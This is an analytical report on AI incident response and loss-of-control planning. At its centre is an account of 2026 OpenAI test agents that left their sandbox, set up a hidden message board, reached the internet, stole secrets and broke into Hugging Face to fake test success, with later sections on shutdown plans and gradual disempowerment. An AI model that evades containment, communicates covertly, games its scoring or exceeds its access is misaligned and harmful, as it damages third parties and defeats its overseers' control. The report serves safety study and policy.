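Leaving dangerous material out of the training data has proved more durable, because a model cannot recover knowledge it never had. In some experiments, models trained this way resisted later attempts to teach them the missing material far better than models given safeguards only after training. But the method has worked better for whole fields of science than for general tendencies such as rudeness, and it is hard to apply to hacking, where attackers and defenders need much of the same knowledge. A model trained this way can also still answer from a textbook that a user gives it.

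Data filtering has to happen before training, so it is a form of prevention. Unlearning also has to happen before release if the weights will be public. After release, even a perfect unlearning method would only produce a new, safer version, and anyone who wanted the removed knowledge could keep using the old one.

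## The OpenAI and Hugging Face incident as a test of recovery

The model that did most of the damage at Hugging Face in July 2026 should have been easy to stop, because only OpenAI's staff could use it. OpenAI was testing it and GPT-5.6 Sol on a set of hacking tasks called ExploitGym when agents left their isolated environment and entered another company's systems. OpenAI could have ended the tests at any time, but for weeks the people responsible for responding did not understand what the agents were doing.

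### From the first message to the alert

OpenAI meant most of the agents to work separately. Some began leaving notes for one another on an internal service that supplied them with software, and this became a message board. The first message, on 12 May, asked whether anyone had a missing file. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) gives the dates from which these delays follow:

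| Event | Date | Days before OpenAI's alert on 19 July |
|---|---|---|
| An agent leaves the first unsanctioned message | 12 May | 68 |
| Agents gain unintended internet access | 26 May | 54 |
| Agents' activity causes an outage | 4 July | 15 |
| Agents re-establish the message board on the rebuilt service | 8 July | 11 |
| The intrusion at Hugging Face begins | 11 July | 8 |
| Hugging Face discloses the intrusion | 16 July | 3 |

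OpenAI linked its alert to the Hugging Face intrusion on 20 July, and said so publicly the next day.

The detection delay was 68 days counted from the first message, or eight counted from the intrusion. The first message was a request for a missing file and harmed nobody, so eight days is the fairer measure of how long the damage at Hugging Face went unrecognised at OpenAI. That is less than the 14-day median in Mandiant's 2025 investigations, but the agents moved much faster than most intruders. According to OpenAI's technical report, they needed less than 13 hours to get from running code on a single Hugging Face machine to administrator-level access in several of the company's clusters.

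### Sightings that did not reach the responders

Several people at OpenAI had seen part of the problem earlier. In late May, an internal team noticed an agent using the message board and agents reaching the internet when they should not have. On 27 June, a security tool flagged activity on the research network. Responders traced it to an ExploitGym test and found that agents were using the software service as a message board. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the test.

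After the outage on 4 July, OpenAI opened a security incident, and responders found that somebody or something had taken over the service with administrator privileges. But the leaders in charge of detection and response had not heard what their colleagues had learned in May and June. OpenAI reports that these leaders did not know about the message board or why it mattered that the agents were communicating.

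It is therefore debatable whether 19 July was the date of detection. On 27 June, 46 days after the first message, the on-call staff knew about the message board and could have recommended stopping the test. They did not recognise the danger, and a faster alarm would not have helped them do so.

OpenAI explains that the agents' behaviour did not fit neatly into its existing categories of safety and security incidents. The test itself probably contributed too, because ExploitGym asks models to break into software, so signs of hacking could look like the test working as intended.

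### A repair that left the cause in place

On 5 July, OpenAI took the damaged service offline and revoked the agents' credentials. The technical report says a rebuilt version came online early on 6 July, although OpenAI's other account lists the rebuild under 8 July. Staff had blocked the weaknesses they knew about, and the rebuild had erased the message board. Hacking tests resumed on 7 July. Agents reached the internet again just after midnight on 8 July, less than 47 hours after the rebuilt service started, and by that afternoon they had a new message board.

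The rebuild restored a clean copy of the service, but much of the cause was in the model, and reinstalling the service could not remove what the model had learned. OpenAI had trained the model during the weeks when agents had the first message board and unintended internet access. It later found that cheating, probing the surroundings and serious forms of unauthorised communication had all become more common during a training run that contributed to the model. In some cases the training had rewarded this behaviour.

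The test also gave the agents a reason to keep looking for a way out. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of its 898 tasks, and some of these may be impossible. These unsolved tasks made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the new message board. OpenAI's models rarely gave up, and the longer they worked on a task, the more likely they were to join in.

Unlike an ordinary intruder, this one was part of OpenAI's own test, which OpenAI restarted. NIST advises responders to have a basic idea of what an intruder is trying to do, but there is little sign that OpenAI's responders had one on 6 July.

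### How the attack grew and ended

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes what happened next. METR, which evaluates AI models, investigated with Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in these tests. About 1,200 of them used the new message board, sending more than 70,000 messages and files by 13 July, and about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. They seem to have mainly wanted clues about how the test was scored, so that they could fake success on impossible tasks. OpenAI adds that many already had an answer its scoring program would have accepted, so they had nothing to gain from the attack.

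Those aims limited the damage. Most of the roughly 17,600 actions that Hugging Face reconstructed achieved nothing. Adrien Carreira, a Hugging Face employee, said that the agent ran every destructive cloud command only as a simulation (Fortune, 2026). Intruders with similar access who wanted to wipe the company's data could have done so.

The attack also slowed before OpenAI knew about it. Many of the agents' runs ended early on 12 July, and METR could not establish why. Some agents continued into 13 July, when they copied Hugging Face's source code. Hugging Face detected the intrusion that week and removed what remained before it knew whose agents they were.

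Hugging Face detected the attack faster than OpenAI did, but the agents had still spread through its systems over a weekend. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company has since changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week. Its investigators first tried to analyse the attack with commercial AI models, but the models' safety filters blocked the requests because they contained real attack commands. The investigators then used an open model on Hugging Face's own computers, which did in hours what would usually have taken days.

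### What the companies repaired and what they could not recall

Hugging Face fixed the flaws the agents had used to get in, rebuilt the compromised machines and replaced the affected credentials. It checked that its published software was clean and found no evidence that anyone had tampered with the public models and datasets on its site.

OpenAI took its first steps to stop the tests more than five and a half hours after the alert at 12:03 UTC on 19 July. In that time, agents read 956 stored secrets, such as passwords and keys, and took control of a machine outside the container that was supposed to confine them. Some of that day's agents were running a different internal model and had regained administrator access using material that earlier agents had left behind, so shutting down only the original model would not have ended the problem.

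In the first hours of 20 July, OpenAI's responders removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created and disabled 311 storage areas that agents had used for messages. They also began rebuilding the affected systems and later removed the software service from that research environment.

OpenAI then had to withdraw the model. By 23 July, it had shut down all work with that family of models and locked away their weights, and on 25 July it stopped all training and use of the main model and its derivatives. On 29 July it shut down another saved version from the same family that the earlier search had missed. OpenAI (2026) says it deactivated and encrypted the main model and restricted researchers' access to it. A complete recall was possible because the weights had never been public, but OpenAI still took ten days from the alert to find the last known version.

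Nobody could take back the copied information. Agents had downloaded four private code repositories and a 731-megabyte private file from a hacking test, and had put some private data into public datasets. Changing a stolen password makes it useless, but Hugging Face has no similar way to make source code secret again. A private test may also lose some of its value if later models train on material leaked from it.

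### New safeguards and the September pause

OpenAI immediately paused use of its most advanced models in research clusters for any work that could run code or use tools with internet access. OpenAI reported on 18 August that it fairly quickly restored a more limited way of running code, then reviewed each kind of work separately. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported in August that OpenAI had also paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model learns by trial and reward. That run was still on hold on 26 August.

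OpenAI already used automated monitors that read the reasoning its models write as they work, but it had not applied them to these tests. It now requires them whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools in reinforcement learning or in a test. After the most severe alerts, OpenAI expects responders to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

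OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face, early enough to prevent the intrusion. But OpenAI used what it learned from this incident to make its monitors better at recognising such behaviour, so the estimate is weak evidence of how they would perform in the next one.

The next incident came on 20 September. An agent in a training task was supposed to search a stored copy of the web, but it found a gap in the network restrictions and reached a public chatbot service. According to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026), OpenAI's safety case, its written argument that the training was safe, had assumed that the model could not reach the live internet. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reported that the kill switch also failed.

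OpenAI stopped that training run, then paused all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. It says the pause lasted from 20 September to 1 October, but *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) reports that the decision on the wider halt came on 25 September. Even if the later date is correct, OpenAI reacted much faster than it had to the unintended internet access in May, which did not lead to a pause for weeks.

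In *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, OpenAI describes a central system that can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of a halt order. The company now runs its most advanced training without live internet access and has its strongest models continually test the containment.

The halt system would have helped on 19 July, when agents gained further access while responders were still investigating. Under the new rules, a severe alert that nobody can explain should lead to a halt about half an hour after it reaches a responder, instead of more than five hours. But the 35-second halt begins only when somebody orders it. On 27 June the staff decided a halt was unnecessary, so a faster system would not have helped.

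### What the outside investigators could check

Most of what is known about OpenAI's response comes from OpenAI. Three researchers from METR and Redwood Research spent a total of six days at the company. OpenAI set the period they could examine, 26 June to 13 July, and they concentrated on the last week. Their remit excluded the earlier incidents in training, the later attack on OpenAI's own systems, and OpenAI's investigation and planned repairs. They could therefore describe the agents' behaviour in detail, but did not assess why the alert came so late or whether the repairs were adequate.

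OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the researchers' report, although METR states that nothing important to the conclusions was removed, apart from exceptions noted in the report. The researchers relied heavily on AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable, to analyse about 1,300 very long transcripts of agents' work. Their data did not include a small part of the activity. METR took no payment, but it acknowledges that its wish not to discourage other companies from inviting investigators influenced its editorial judgement.

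Hugging Face's account provides a separate check on part of the story. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion before OpenAI knew of its own involvement, and had already replaced two of the credentials that OpenAI later found among the agents' files.

### A contained warning or a failure of detection

OpenAI calls the incident a "warning shot". On this reading, the harm was limited, both companies repaired most of it, and OpenAI responded with safeguards that it might otherwise have introduced later or not at all. OpenAI's customer data and products were unaffected. If the first agents to break out had run on a more capable model, they could have done far more harm before OpenAI learned the same lesson.

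Critics say OpenAI found out too late. The Decoder points out that OpenAI took at least a week after the first problematic behaviour to realise that its models were responsible, and by then Hugging Face had contacted the FBI. Counting from the first message, the delay was nearly ten weeks. Marcus argues in *OpenAI’s disconcerting hack of HuggingFace* that developers address AI's problems with "afterthought, rather than forethought". OpenAI accepts that it should have responded sooner to some early signals.

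The critics are right about detection. OpenAI's alert came six days after the main attack had ended, too late to limit the damage at Hugging Face. The outcome depended on Hugging Face's defences, on agents that were not trying to destroy anything, and on runs that happened to end. A company planning to recover from the next incident cannot count on the last two.

Preventing the incident would probably have taken little effort, too. In experiments afterward, OpenAI found that the instructions and software it uses in its products could make models more than 100 times less likely to attack the surrounding infrastructure during ExploitGym. It had intentionally left out the safeguards for long-running models that it described in a July post, because it wanted to measure the models' full hacking ability. That aim was reasonable, but OpenAI could have monitored the tests without making the models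 any worse at hacking.

The warning led to real improvements, including a much faster halt in September, but it did not prevent a second escape. OpenAI was also still uncovering earlier problems. On 25 September, it disclosed that its agents had gone beyond their instructions on US government websites during the summer. They had apparently obtained only public information, but the agencies learned about the agents' activity months later.

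## Response plans for AI systems outside human control

OpenAI could stop the agents that attacked Hugging Face because they depended on computers that OpenAI controlled. Since 2025, several researchers have planned for an AI system that its developer cannot simply switch off, perhaps because it has copied itself to computers in many countries or because too many essential services depend on it. Nobody has had to carry out such a plan, so the case for each one rests on argument, comparisons with other emergencies and a few exercises.

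### Accidents, adversaries and severity

Gruetzemacher's May 2026 framework covers only incidents in which regaining control would be extremely costly or impossible. Its response plans deal with incidents in which control could be regained, but at extreme cost.

The framework also distinguishes between accidental and adversarial loss of control. In the accidental case, no AI system is trying to escape, but automated systems might, for example, compete for electricity or money faster than anyone can intervene. In the adversarial case, a system deliberately works to undermine human control.

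For accidents, Gruetzemacher recommends circuit breakers that automatically disconnect AI systems. Stock exchanges already halt trading automatically when prices fall too fast, and nuclear reactors shut down when a reading leaves the safe range. Disconnecting the systems usually ends the accident, and staff can then investigate and reconnect them. If the breaker fails, it should leave the systems disconnected. For adversaries, Gruetzemacher recommends a ladder of increasingly severe measures, an idea from nuclear strategy. Officials order each step deliberately and keep it in force until they have verified that the threat is gone.

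Both kinds of response come in three classes:

| Class | Scale | Response to an accident | Response to an adversary |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | One data centre at most | Automatic kill switches, compulsory human approval | Closer monitoring, isolating particular systems |
| 1 | Groups of data centres, networks, robots | Emergency shutdown orders, splitting national networks | Cutting networks and computing power, with other countries' help |
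| 2 | Essential infrastructure over a wide area | Simultaneous shutdowns in several countries | Shutting down power and factories despite catastrophic harm |

The OpenAI incident of July 2026 needed only Class 0 measures, and was probably too easy to stop to count as a loss of control under this definition. It also shows how hard it might be to tell an accident from an adversary. The agents worked together to get round restrictions, as an adversary would, but apparently only to get test answers, with no wider aim of escaping control. Gruetzemacher accepts that responders must recognise which kind of incident they face, but does not explain how. Mistaking an adversary for an accident would be the worse error, because staff might investigate briefly, reset the breaker and reconnect the system.

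### Removing the cause before lifting containment

Containment in this framework means cutting an AI system off from the resources it runs on, such as computing, networks and power. The system may survive while confined. If responders then lift the restrictions, it can start again with information about how its first attempt failed. An adversarial system might also have copied itself to hidden locations before it was contained.

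Each day that responders spend looking for such copies is another day without networks or power, so they would be under great pressure to restore both early. Gruetzemacher suggests that they could restore service in part, for example by turning the power back on while keeping networks disconnected. The surest way to remove the copies would be to replace all the networks and computers, but Gruetzemacher doubts that anyone would do this unless the damage was already close to existential.

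How long to keep looking depends on how much responders learn from a day in which they find nothing. Suppose they believe there is a chance $h$ that a hidden copy remains, and a day's search would find it with probability $d$. After $n$ days without a find,

$$P(\text{a copy remains}) = \frac{h(1-d)^n}{h(1-d)^n + 1 - h}$$

Suppose there is initially a 50% chance that a copy remains ($h$), and a day's search has a 20% chance of finding it if it does ($d$). Ten days of finding nothing then reduce the chance that a copy remains to about 10%. But if the copy lies dormant and $d$ is only 1%, the chance falls only to 47%. A long quiet spell after an earthquake is good evidence that people can go home, because geological faults do not react to rescuers. An adversary can react to a search by hiding, so a quiet spell may not be evidence that it is gone.

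Natural disaster planners also assume that hazards don't choose where to strike. Suppose a system has ten separate weak points, and each would withstand a hit 95% of the time. A hazard that hits one of them at random gets through 5% of the time. An adversary that can try all ten gets through about 40% of the time, since $1 - 0.95^{10} \approx 0.40$. A good record against storms and equipment failures is therefore poor evidence that a power grid could withstand a hostile AI system.

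Responding to an AI system is easier than responding to a flood in one respect, because people can deter an adversary. Gruetzemacher argues that a system would be less likely to attempt a takeover if people could credibly shut down its infrastructure and cope with the consequences. But deterrence might fail against a system that expects its developer to replace it soon. Gruetzemacher thinks such a system might take large risks, presumably because it would have little to lose.

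### What the RAND and Apollo plans add

Gruetzemacher leaves detection to others and expects the response to work even if detection is poor. That seems optimistic, since even an automatic breaker needs a signal to trip it. Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025) focus on detection in *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*. They found no consensus on which abilities could lead to a loss of control or on the best warning signs, and no clear thresholds for when an incident should trigger an emergency response. OpenAI's staff had the same problem in June 2026, when they found the agents' message board but saw no need to stop the test.

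According to Somani and colleagues, detection relies mostly on developers' own tests and monitoring, with little outside checking. The *International AI Safety Report* by Bengio and colleagues adds that models now more often distinguish tests from real use, so tests can miss dangerous abilities. Somani and colleagues want governments and developers to agree on detection criteria, developers to rehearse escalating an alarm, and governments to consider mandatory reporting. Benjamin Boudreaux and colleagues, also at RAND, argued in 2025 that response planning is urgent and outlined how to begin. Gruetzemacher says Boudreaux and colleagues focus on the institutions and governance a plan would need.

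The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* proposes seven warning signs, including scheming, deception and manipulation of human operators. A shared list would help people recognise these behaviours. But a system that is good at deception would show the fewest signs of it, so the list may work best on less capable systems.

Apollo Research's playbook, by Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), sorts incidents into three degrees by their severity and how hard they are to interrupt. A deviation causes some harm, but less economic damage than the US government's threshold for identifying a national emergency. Bounded loss of control causes great damage that people can still contain, perhaps at great cost. Strict loss of control is permanent and ends in human extinction. Bounded loss of control roughly matches Gruetzemacher's extremely costly incidents, but strict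 loss of control is narrower than Gruetzemacher's impossible ones. Stix and colleagues leave out permanent disempowerment because it is too uncertain for their method, which uses economic damage as a proxy for severity and persistence.

Most of their practical advice is preventive. They recommend that organisations limit where they use an AI system, which tools it has and what it may do without permission. They expect these limits to weaken as commercial and strategic pressure grows, until some AI system has enough access and ability to cause a loss of control if anything goes wrong. Even a well-aligned system might malfunction, so they conclude that society is very unlikely to avoid a loss of control forever.

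That conclusion depends on how the risk changes over time. If the annual chance of a loss of control stays at 1%, the chance of at least one in a century is about 63%. If it starts at 1% and halves every year, the total chance never reaches 2%. Stix and colleagues give no estimate of the risk and assume the worse case, partly on the basis of the precautionary principle. They call for emergency plans that are easy to put into action, but leave the details to others.

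### What a large-scale shutdown would cost

In *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, Vermeer (2025) assessed three ways the United States might act alone and at short notice against a hostile AI system that had spread around the world, and found that none looked reliable.

The most drastic response plan is to detonate nuclear weapons at high altitude, so that the electromagnetic pulse damages electronics on the ground. Nobody knows how well this would work, because ordinary buildings provide some shielding. Covering even a tenth of the world's land might take about 150 detonations, and other nuclear powers could easily mistake them for an attack. The pulse might also harm people's ability to fight back more than it harmed the AI system.

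Shutting down the internet would disrupt finance, public safety and the control systems of essential infrastructure. The internet has no single off switch, so a shutdown would probably need many companies and governments to act together, and some traffic would continue anyway. A shutdown would only contain the AI system, and people would then have to organise its removal without the internet.

The remaining option is a specialised AI tool that hunts the hostile system or competes with it for computing power. This would do less damage to infrastructure, and Vermeer thinks it relatively more likely to work. The tool's main advantage would be legitimate access to whole data centres, while the hostile system would have to steal computing power. But no such tool exists, and the restrictions needed to keep it under control might prevent it from defeating the hostile system.

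Vermeer concludes that preventing such a crisis is paramount. Vermeer does not examine local measures, such as cutting the power to one data centre, but suggests that these would be better whenever responders can identify the target. The study is therefore evidence against relying on a response after an AI system has spread worldwide, but it provides little evidence about a quick response before then. Gruetzemacher, who reviewed the paper before publication, adds that a partial network shutdown could still disrupt a hostile system, although the system would probably keep spreading.

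Even a shutdown that works may not be worth its cost. Gruetzemacher proposes ordering one only when the damage from the incident is roughly as large as the damage from the shutdown itself. A fuller rule would take account of uncertainty. If $\pi$ is the chance that the threat is real, $e$ the chance that the shutdown would stop it, $D$ the damage it would prevent and $S$ the damage it would cause, a shutdown is worthwhile on average when

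$$\pi\, e\, D > S$$

Suppose the threat would do 1,000 units of damage ($D$) and a shutdown would do 100 units of harm ($S$). After one day, officials think there is a 15% chance that the threat is real and an 80% chance that a shutdown would stop it. The expected benefit of a shutdown is 120 units, which is more than $S$, so they should act. After a week they are 90% sure the threat is real, but the system has spread and a shutdown has only a 10% chance of working. The expected benefit has fallen to 90 units, which is less than $S$, so a shutdown is no longer worthwhile because officials waited for stronger evidence.

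Officials who acted on the first day would shut down essential services over a threat with an 85% chance of being false. Few governments would do that, so Gruetzemacher wants to prepare in advance so that shutdowns do less harm. If backup power and stores of food and medicine reduced $S$ to 50 units, the shutdown would be worthwhile on either day.

### The case for resilience

In *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024), Jamie Bernardi and colleagues argue more broadly that society should prepare for advanced AI to become widespread. As an AI system with a given ability becomes cheaper to build, more people can build one, and restricting developers becomes less effective. Society therefore also needs to reduce the harm such systems do, by avoiding harmful uses, defending against them and remedying the damage. For cyberattacks on a water company, for example, this might mean penalties for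 attackers, better-protected pumps and a reserve supply.

Resilience also helps with what Bengio and colleagues call the evidence dilemma. Governments that act early may commit to measures that do not work, but waiting for firm evidence leaves people exposed. A food stockpile is useful after a pandemic, a cyberattack or a deliberate shutdown, so a government can justify one without first settling how dangerous AI is.

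In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan call societal resilience the most neglected defence against AI risks. They expect AI to transform society, but at a pace set mainly by how quickly people and organisations change. If they are right, institutions will have time to adapt to many of its effects. In *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, Jackson (2026) presents resilience as a core part of a competitive national strategy. This framing may appeal to governments that would reject a slowdown.

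Gruetzemacher likewise considers resilience easier to achieve politically than a pause in AI development, but also reports that no country has acted on research into feeding people after a global catastrophe. Building resilience avoids a fight with AI companies, but like flood defences, it still has to compete for money with more visible needs.

### Fast attacks and permanent takeovers

Kapoor and colleagues' argument about pace is weakest for attacks on systems that people already use, because the attacker does not have to wait for anyone to adopt anything. The Singapore Consensus by Bengio and colleagues reports that new AI models have raised the number of real vulnerabilities found in some critical software by more than 1,000%. Defenders can use the same discoveries, but their organisations still have to test and install each patch.

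Gruetzemacher's plan has a gap for attacks that are fast and very large. Class 2 measures require near-certainty and approval at the highest political level, and Gruetzemacher accepts that responders may not reach that certainty quickly. Automatic breakers are fast enough, but a false alarm that cut power to a continent would itself be a catastrophe. Gruetzemacher would consider using them on this scale only in extreme circumstances, such as when people might otherwise lose the ability to respond.

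Some protections work however quickly a disruption arrives because nobody has to make a decision. A hospital generator starts when the mains fail, whatever the cause. It runs only until its fuel is gone, so it protects best against sudden, short disruptions. A long search for hidden copies of an AI system could outlast the fuel.

Resilience has to work before people lose control if it is to protect against a permanent takeover. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that people would not get a second try against a superintelligent system. Gruetzemacher, drawing on research at RAND, replies that people do not need to outsmart such a system if they can rely on physical and mathematical limits that no intelligence can overcome. For example, robots could have hardware that stops them working unless people regularly renew their authorisation, and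 power stations could keep a manual shutdown that no software can override.

These measures would probably help, because they would force an AI system to use less certain methods, such as persuading the people who hold the keys. But they depend on somebody listing and closing every route to a permanent takeover, and the system may find one that nobody listed. Wildavsky distrusted this kind of anticipation. Gruetzemacher expects that experts would have to keep revising the list, and does not know which organisation could manage the work.

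### Gradual disempowerment

AI systems could take over without an attack. Jan Kulveit and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that economies and governments have served people partly because they needed people. Companies needed workers and customers, and states needed taxpayers and soldiers. If AI systems do this work better and more cheaply, companies and states will have less reason to consider what people want. People's losses of economic and political power could reinforce each other. For example, owners of automated companies might use their wealth to influence the law, and voters with less economic power would find it harder to resist.

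In this scenario, people also lose the ability to repair the damage. Suppose a tax office has 1,000 staff who can do its work without AI, and would need 400 of them to return to the old methods. It hands the work to an AI system. Each year, a tenth of those remaining retire or forget how to do the work, which leaves 430 after eight years and 387 after nine. The office can then no longer go back, although nothing went wrong on any particular day and taxpayers may have had better service throughout.

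Gruetzemacher classes disempowerment as accidental loss of control, but circuit breakers suit it badly because nothing happens suddenly enough to trip one. If a country can no longer feed itself or run its hospitals without AI, disconnecting the AI would also cause the disaster the breaker was supposed to prevent. The Apollo playbook excludes disempowerment, so neither plan offers much help with it.

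The tax office could keep 400 people trained, but it would pay every year for skills it rarely used, and a company that did the same would have higher costs than its competitors. AI developers may already face a version of this problem. According to the Singapore Consensus, they increasingly use AI to oversee other AI systems, and their staff may struggle to check whether that oversight works.

There are good reasons to doubt that such a decline would be permanent, since people can relearn skills and AI could help teach them. Sienicki and Sienicki insist that each step in the argument needs its own evidence, including the final step, where people lose every realistic means of restoring their influence. Nobody has yet provided that evidence. But relearning takes time and political power, and in Kulveit and colleagues' account people are losing political power too. It would be best to act while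 people could still easily reverse the arrangement, but they would see the least reason to do so then.

### What exists by late 2026

Companies and governments have put some of the smaller measures into practice, while the larger ones remain proposals:

| Measure | Status by late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Halting a company's own models | In use at OpenAI |
| Reporting serious incidents to the state | Law in California, and in New York from January 2027 |
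| Assessing the risk of losing control | Included in an EU code of practice; US bill introduced in 2025 |
| Including AI in national emergency planning | In China's plan since February 2025 |
| Rehearsing a government's response | Four simulations at RAND |
| Automatic breakers across many companies | Proposed |
| International shutdown procedures | Proposed |
| National reserves for a deliberate shutdown | Proposed |

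California's Senate Bill 53 requires developers of advanced AI to identify, respond to and report critical safety incidents, and Stix and colleagues note that these include loss of control. Developers have 15 days to report an incident in California and 72 hours in New York, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Even 72 hours is about as long as the main attack on Hugging Face lasted, so although these laws should help governments learn from an incident, they will rarely help anyone contain it.

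China's National Emergency Response Plan lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and epidemics, according to *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025). This shows that the government takes the danger seriously, but it is not evidence that the government has a way to stop such an incident.

The RAND simulations described in *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) came closest to testing a national response. Participants played senior US security officials advising on a worldwide cyberattack by rogue AI agents, and they wanted a detailed plan to exist before a real crisis. The simulations were useful practice for the discussion, but they did not rehearse shutting down any actual network or data centre.

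Progress on legislation may be slow. Romanosky, Treyger and Alhajjar (2026) report in *Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI* that 24 US experts had limited optimism about most of the 11 kinds of measure they considered. But the experts gave their views in early 2025, well before the incidents of 2026, and might now be more hopeful.

Funding for response plans is harder to trace. Philanthropists helped fund Vermeer's study, but studying a shutdown costs much less than preparing a country to survive one. The US Department of Homeland Security is responsible for national resilience, but Gruetzemacher notes that the public cannot tell whether the department's plans would cope with a nationwide loss of essential infrastructure.

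## Whether gradual release teaches developers in time

Although nobody can practice responding to a real worldwide AI catastrophe, AI developers get plenty of practice with smaller failures, and iterative deployment relies on that practice. It applies Wildavsky's trial and error to AI, so it works only if people survive the errors and learn from them soon enough.

### OpenAI's case for early release

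In 2023, OpenAI argued that a gradual transition to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI systems generally smarter than humans, would be better than a sudden one. Most expert predictions about AI had been wrong, so OpenAI wanted to learn from real use. It hoped that releasing weaker systems first would leave fewer situations where people had only "one shot to get it right". It said a gradual transition would also give governments time to regulate and let the public decide what it wanted while the stakes were still fairly low. OpenAI said it would significantly change these plans if the balance between the benefits and dangers of release shifted.

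By 2025, OpenAI had stated its assumptions about progress more explicitly. It had once imagined AGI as a single leap, which developers could practise for only by treating weak systems with exaggerated caution. It now saw AGI as one point in a series of steadily more useful systems. On that view, developers make the next system safe by learning from the current one, so deployment helps safety.

This argument depends on four premises:

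- Progress is gradual, so the next system resembles the current one.
- Minor failures happen before disastrous ones.
- Somebody notices the minor failures.
- The lessons still apply to the next system, and developers use them in time.

OpenAI calls insights from earlier models "useful but not definitive" for later ones. If a model's risks became unacceptable, OpenAI might run it only in a restricted setting, limit it to trusted users, or release tools the model had developed instead of the model.

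Early release helps institutions adapt even if developers learn nothing from it. A government can start writing rules for chatbots, and a school can change its exams.

### Leaps between releases

Nolan (2025), in *OpenAI’s ex-policy lead accuses the company of ‘rewriting’ its AI safety history*, interviewed Robert Trager, co-director of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative. Trager said iterative deployment works best when developers release models very often and change little each time. OpenAI's new systems might differ too much from its old ones for the approach to work well.

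Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes about AI, lists several OpenAI models that seemed like leaps when they appeared, including GPT-3, GPT-4 and o1. In *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy* (2025), Mowshowitz argues that the most important leaps are still to come. A more capable model might get past the existing precautions and then do more damage than earlier models could.

A safeguard can fail suddenly even if capability rises smoothly. A two-metre fence holds a dog that can jump 1.9 metres just as well as it holds one that can jump one metre. An owner who checks only whether the dog is still in the garden will not notice how little margin is left. Small failures would warn the owner only if the dog sometimes got its front paws over the top before it could clear the fence.

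### GPT-2 and the burden of proof

In its 2025 text, OpenAI cited the language model GPT-2 as an example of its former caution. In February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2 but withheld the full model because it feared misuse. It gave some news outlets a limited demonstration, then released a partial version and, months later, the full model. Little of the feared misuse occurred.

Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, took part in those discussions and objected to this account in March 2025. He said OpenAI had already practiced iterative deployment with GPT-2, releasing it in increments and sharing lessons at each step, and that nobody had based the decision on a belief that AGI would arrive suddenly. He worried that the new account placed the burden of proof on people who raise concerns. They would have to present overwhelming evidence of imminent danger, or the company would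 "just keep shipping".

This is a little unfair to OpenAI, which also says the best time to act is before risks fully materialise. But Brundage is right about GPT-2, because a harmless outcome does not prove the caution was a mistake. Mowshowitz adds that the staged release let OpenAI find out whether GPT-2 was dangerous while it could still withdraw the model.

A run of safe releases is weaker evidence than it seems that the next one will be safe. If each release independently had a 10% chance of causing a disaster, ten in a row would still be safe about 35% of the time. The earlier models were also less capable than the next one, so their safety may not carry over to it.

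The burden of proof matters most when the evidence is thin. Suppose tests leave a 5% chance that a new model would cause serious harm. A company that requires proof of safety before release would hold the model back, but one that releases models unless they are proven dangerous would release it.

Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with AI risks, told Nolan that gradual rollouts may expose people to harmful capabilities before developers have dealt with them. Any release meant to reveal faults carries this risk. Releasing first to a small, closely watched group of users reduces the harm, as long as the fault cannot spread beyond them.

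### Problems that trial and error hides

John Wentworth's *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails* (2022) starts from the premise that people will probably survive if developers can see what is wrong with their AI systems and keep fixing it. Wentworth concludes that catastrophe is most likely where this process breaks down, and that safety researchers should concentrate on those cases.

The process might fail because AI suddenly becomes much more capable, or because a system behaves well to deceive its testers. Wentworth thinks more ordinary failures are at least as likely. Suppose a software executive pays programmers to reduce the number of error messages on a dashboard, and the programmers make the software stop reporting errors. The dashboard shows fewer errors, but customers have as much trouble as before and the executive can no longer see it.

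Wentworth argues that reinforcement learning from human feedback has the same flaw. In this method, people judge a model's behaviour and training reinforces whatever they approve of, including behaviour whose faults they miss. In one experiment, a model that was supposed to grasp a ball learned to hold its hand in front of the ball, which looked like grasping to the people watching.

The flattering version of GPT-4o is partly an example of this. The tests and the trial missed the fault, but wider use exposed it within days, as supporters of iterative deployment would expect.

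People may also fail to ask the right question. Wentworth imagines somebody using an AI system to design a cheap fusion generator for a garage. The generator works and would pass every test as a power source, but the inventor publishes the plans without asking whether someone could turn it into a bomb.

Other harms appear too slowly for gradual release to teach developers about them in time. Leaded petrol made engines run more smoothly, but its effects on people's health became clear only after decades of widespread use. Laboratory tests would not have revealed them. If an AI product gradually made its users worse at thinking for themselves, its developer might release dozens of successors before anybody could measure the effect.

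A commenter on the essay objected that iterative design may partly work, and that a method that fixes some problems and hides others might still make AI safe enough. Wentworth replied that companies will fix the visible problems anyway, because customers complain about them, so safety researchers add little by working on those. His reply gives researchers a reason to work on other problems, but it is a weaker reason to reject iterative deployment, since he accepts that companies will fix a good deal through ordinary use.

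### Learning before the critical attempt

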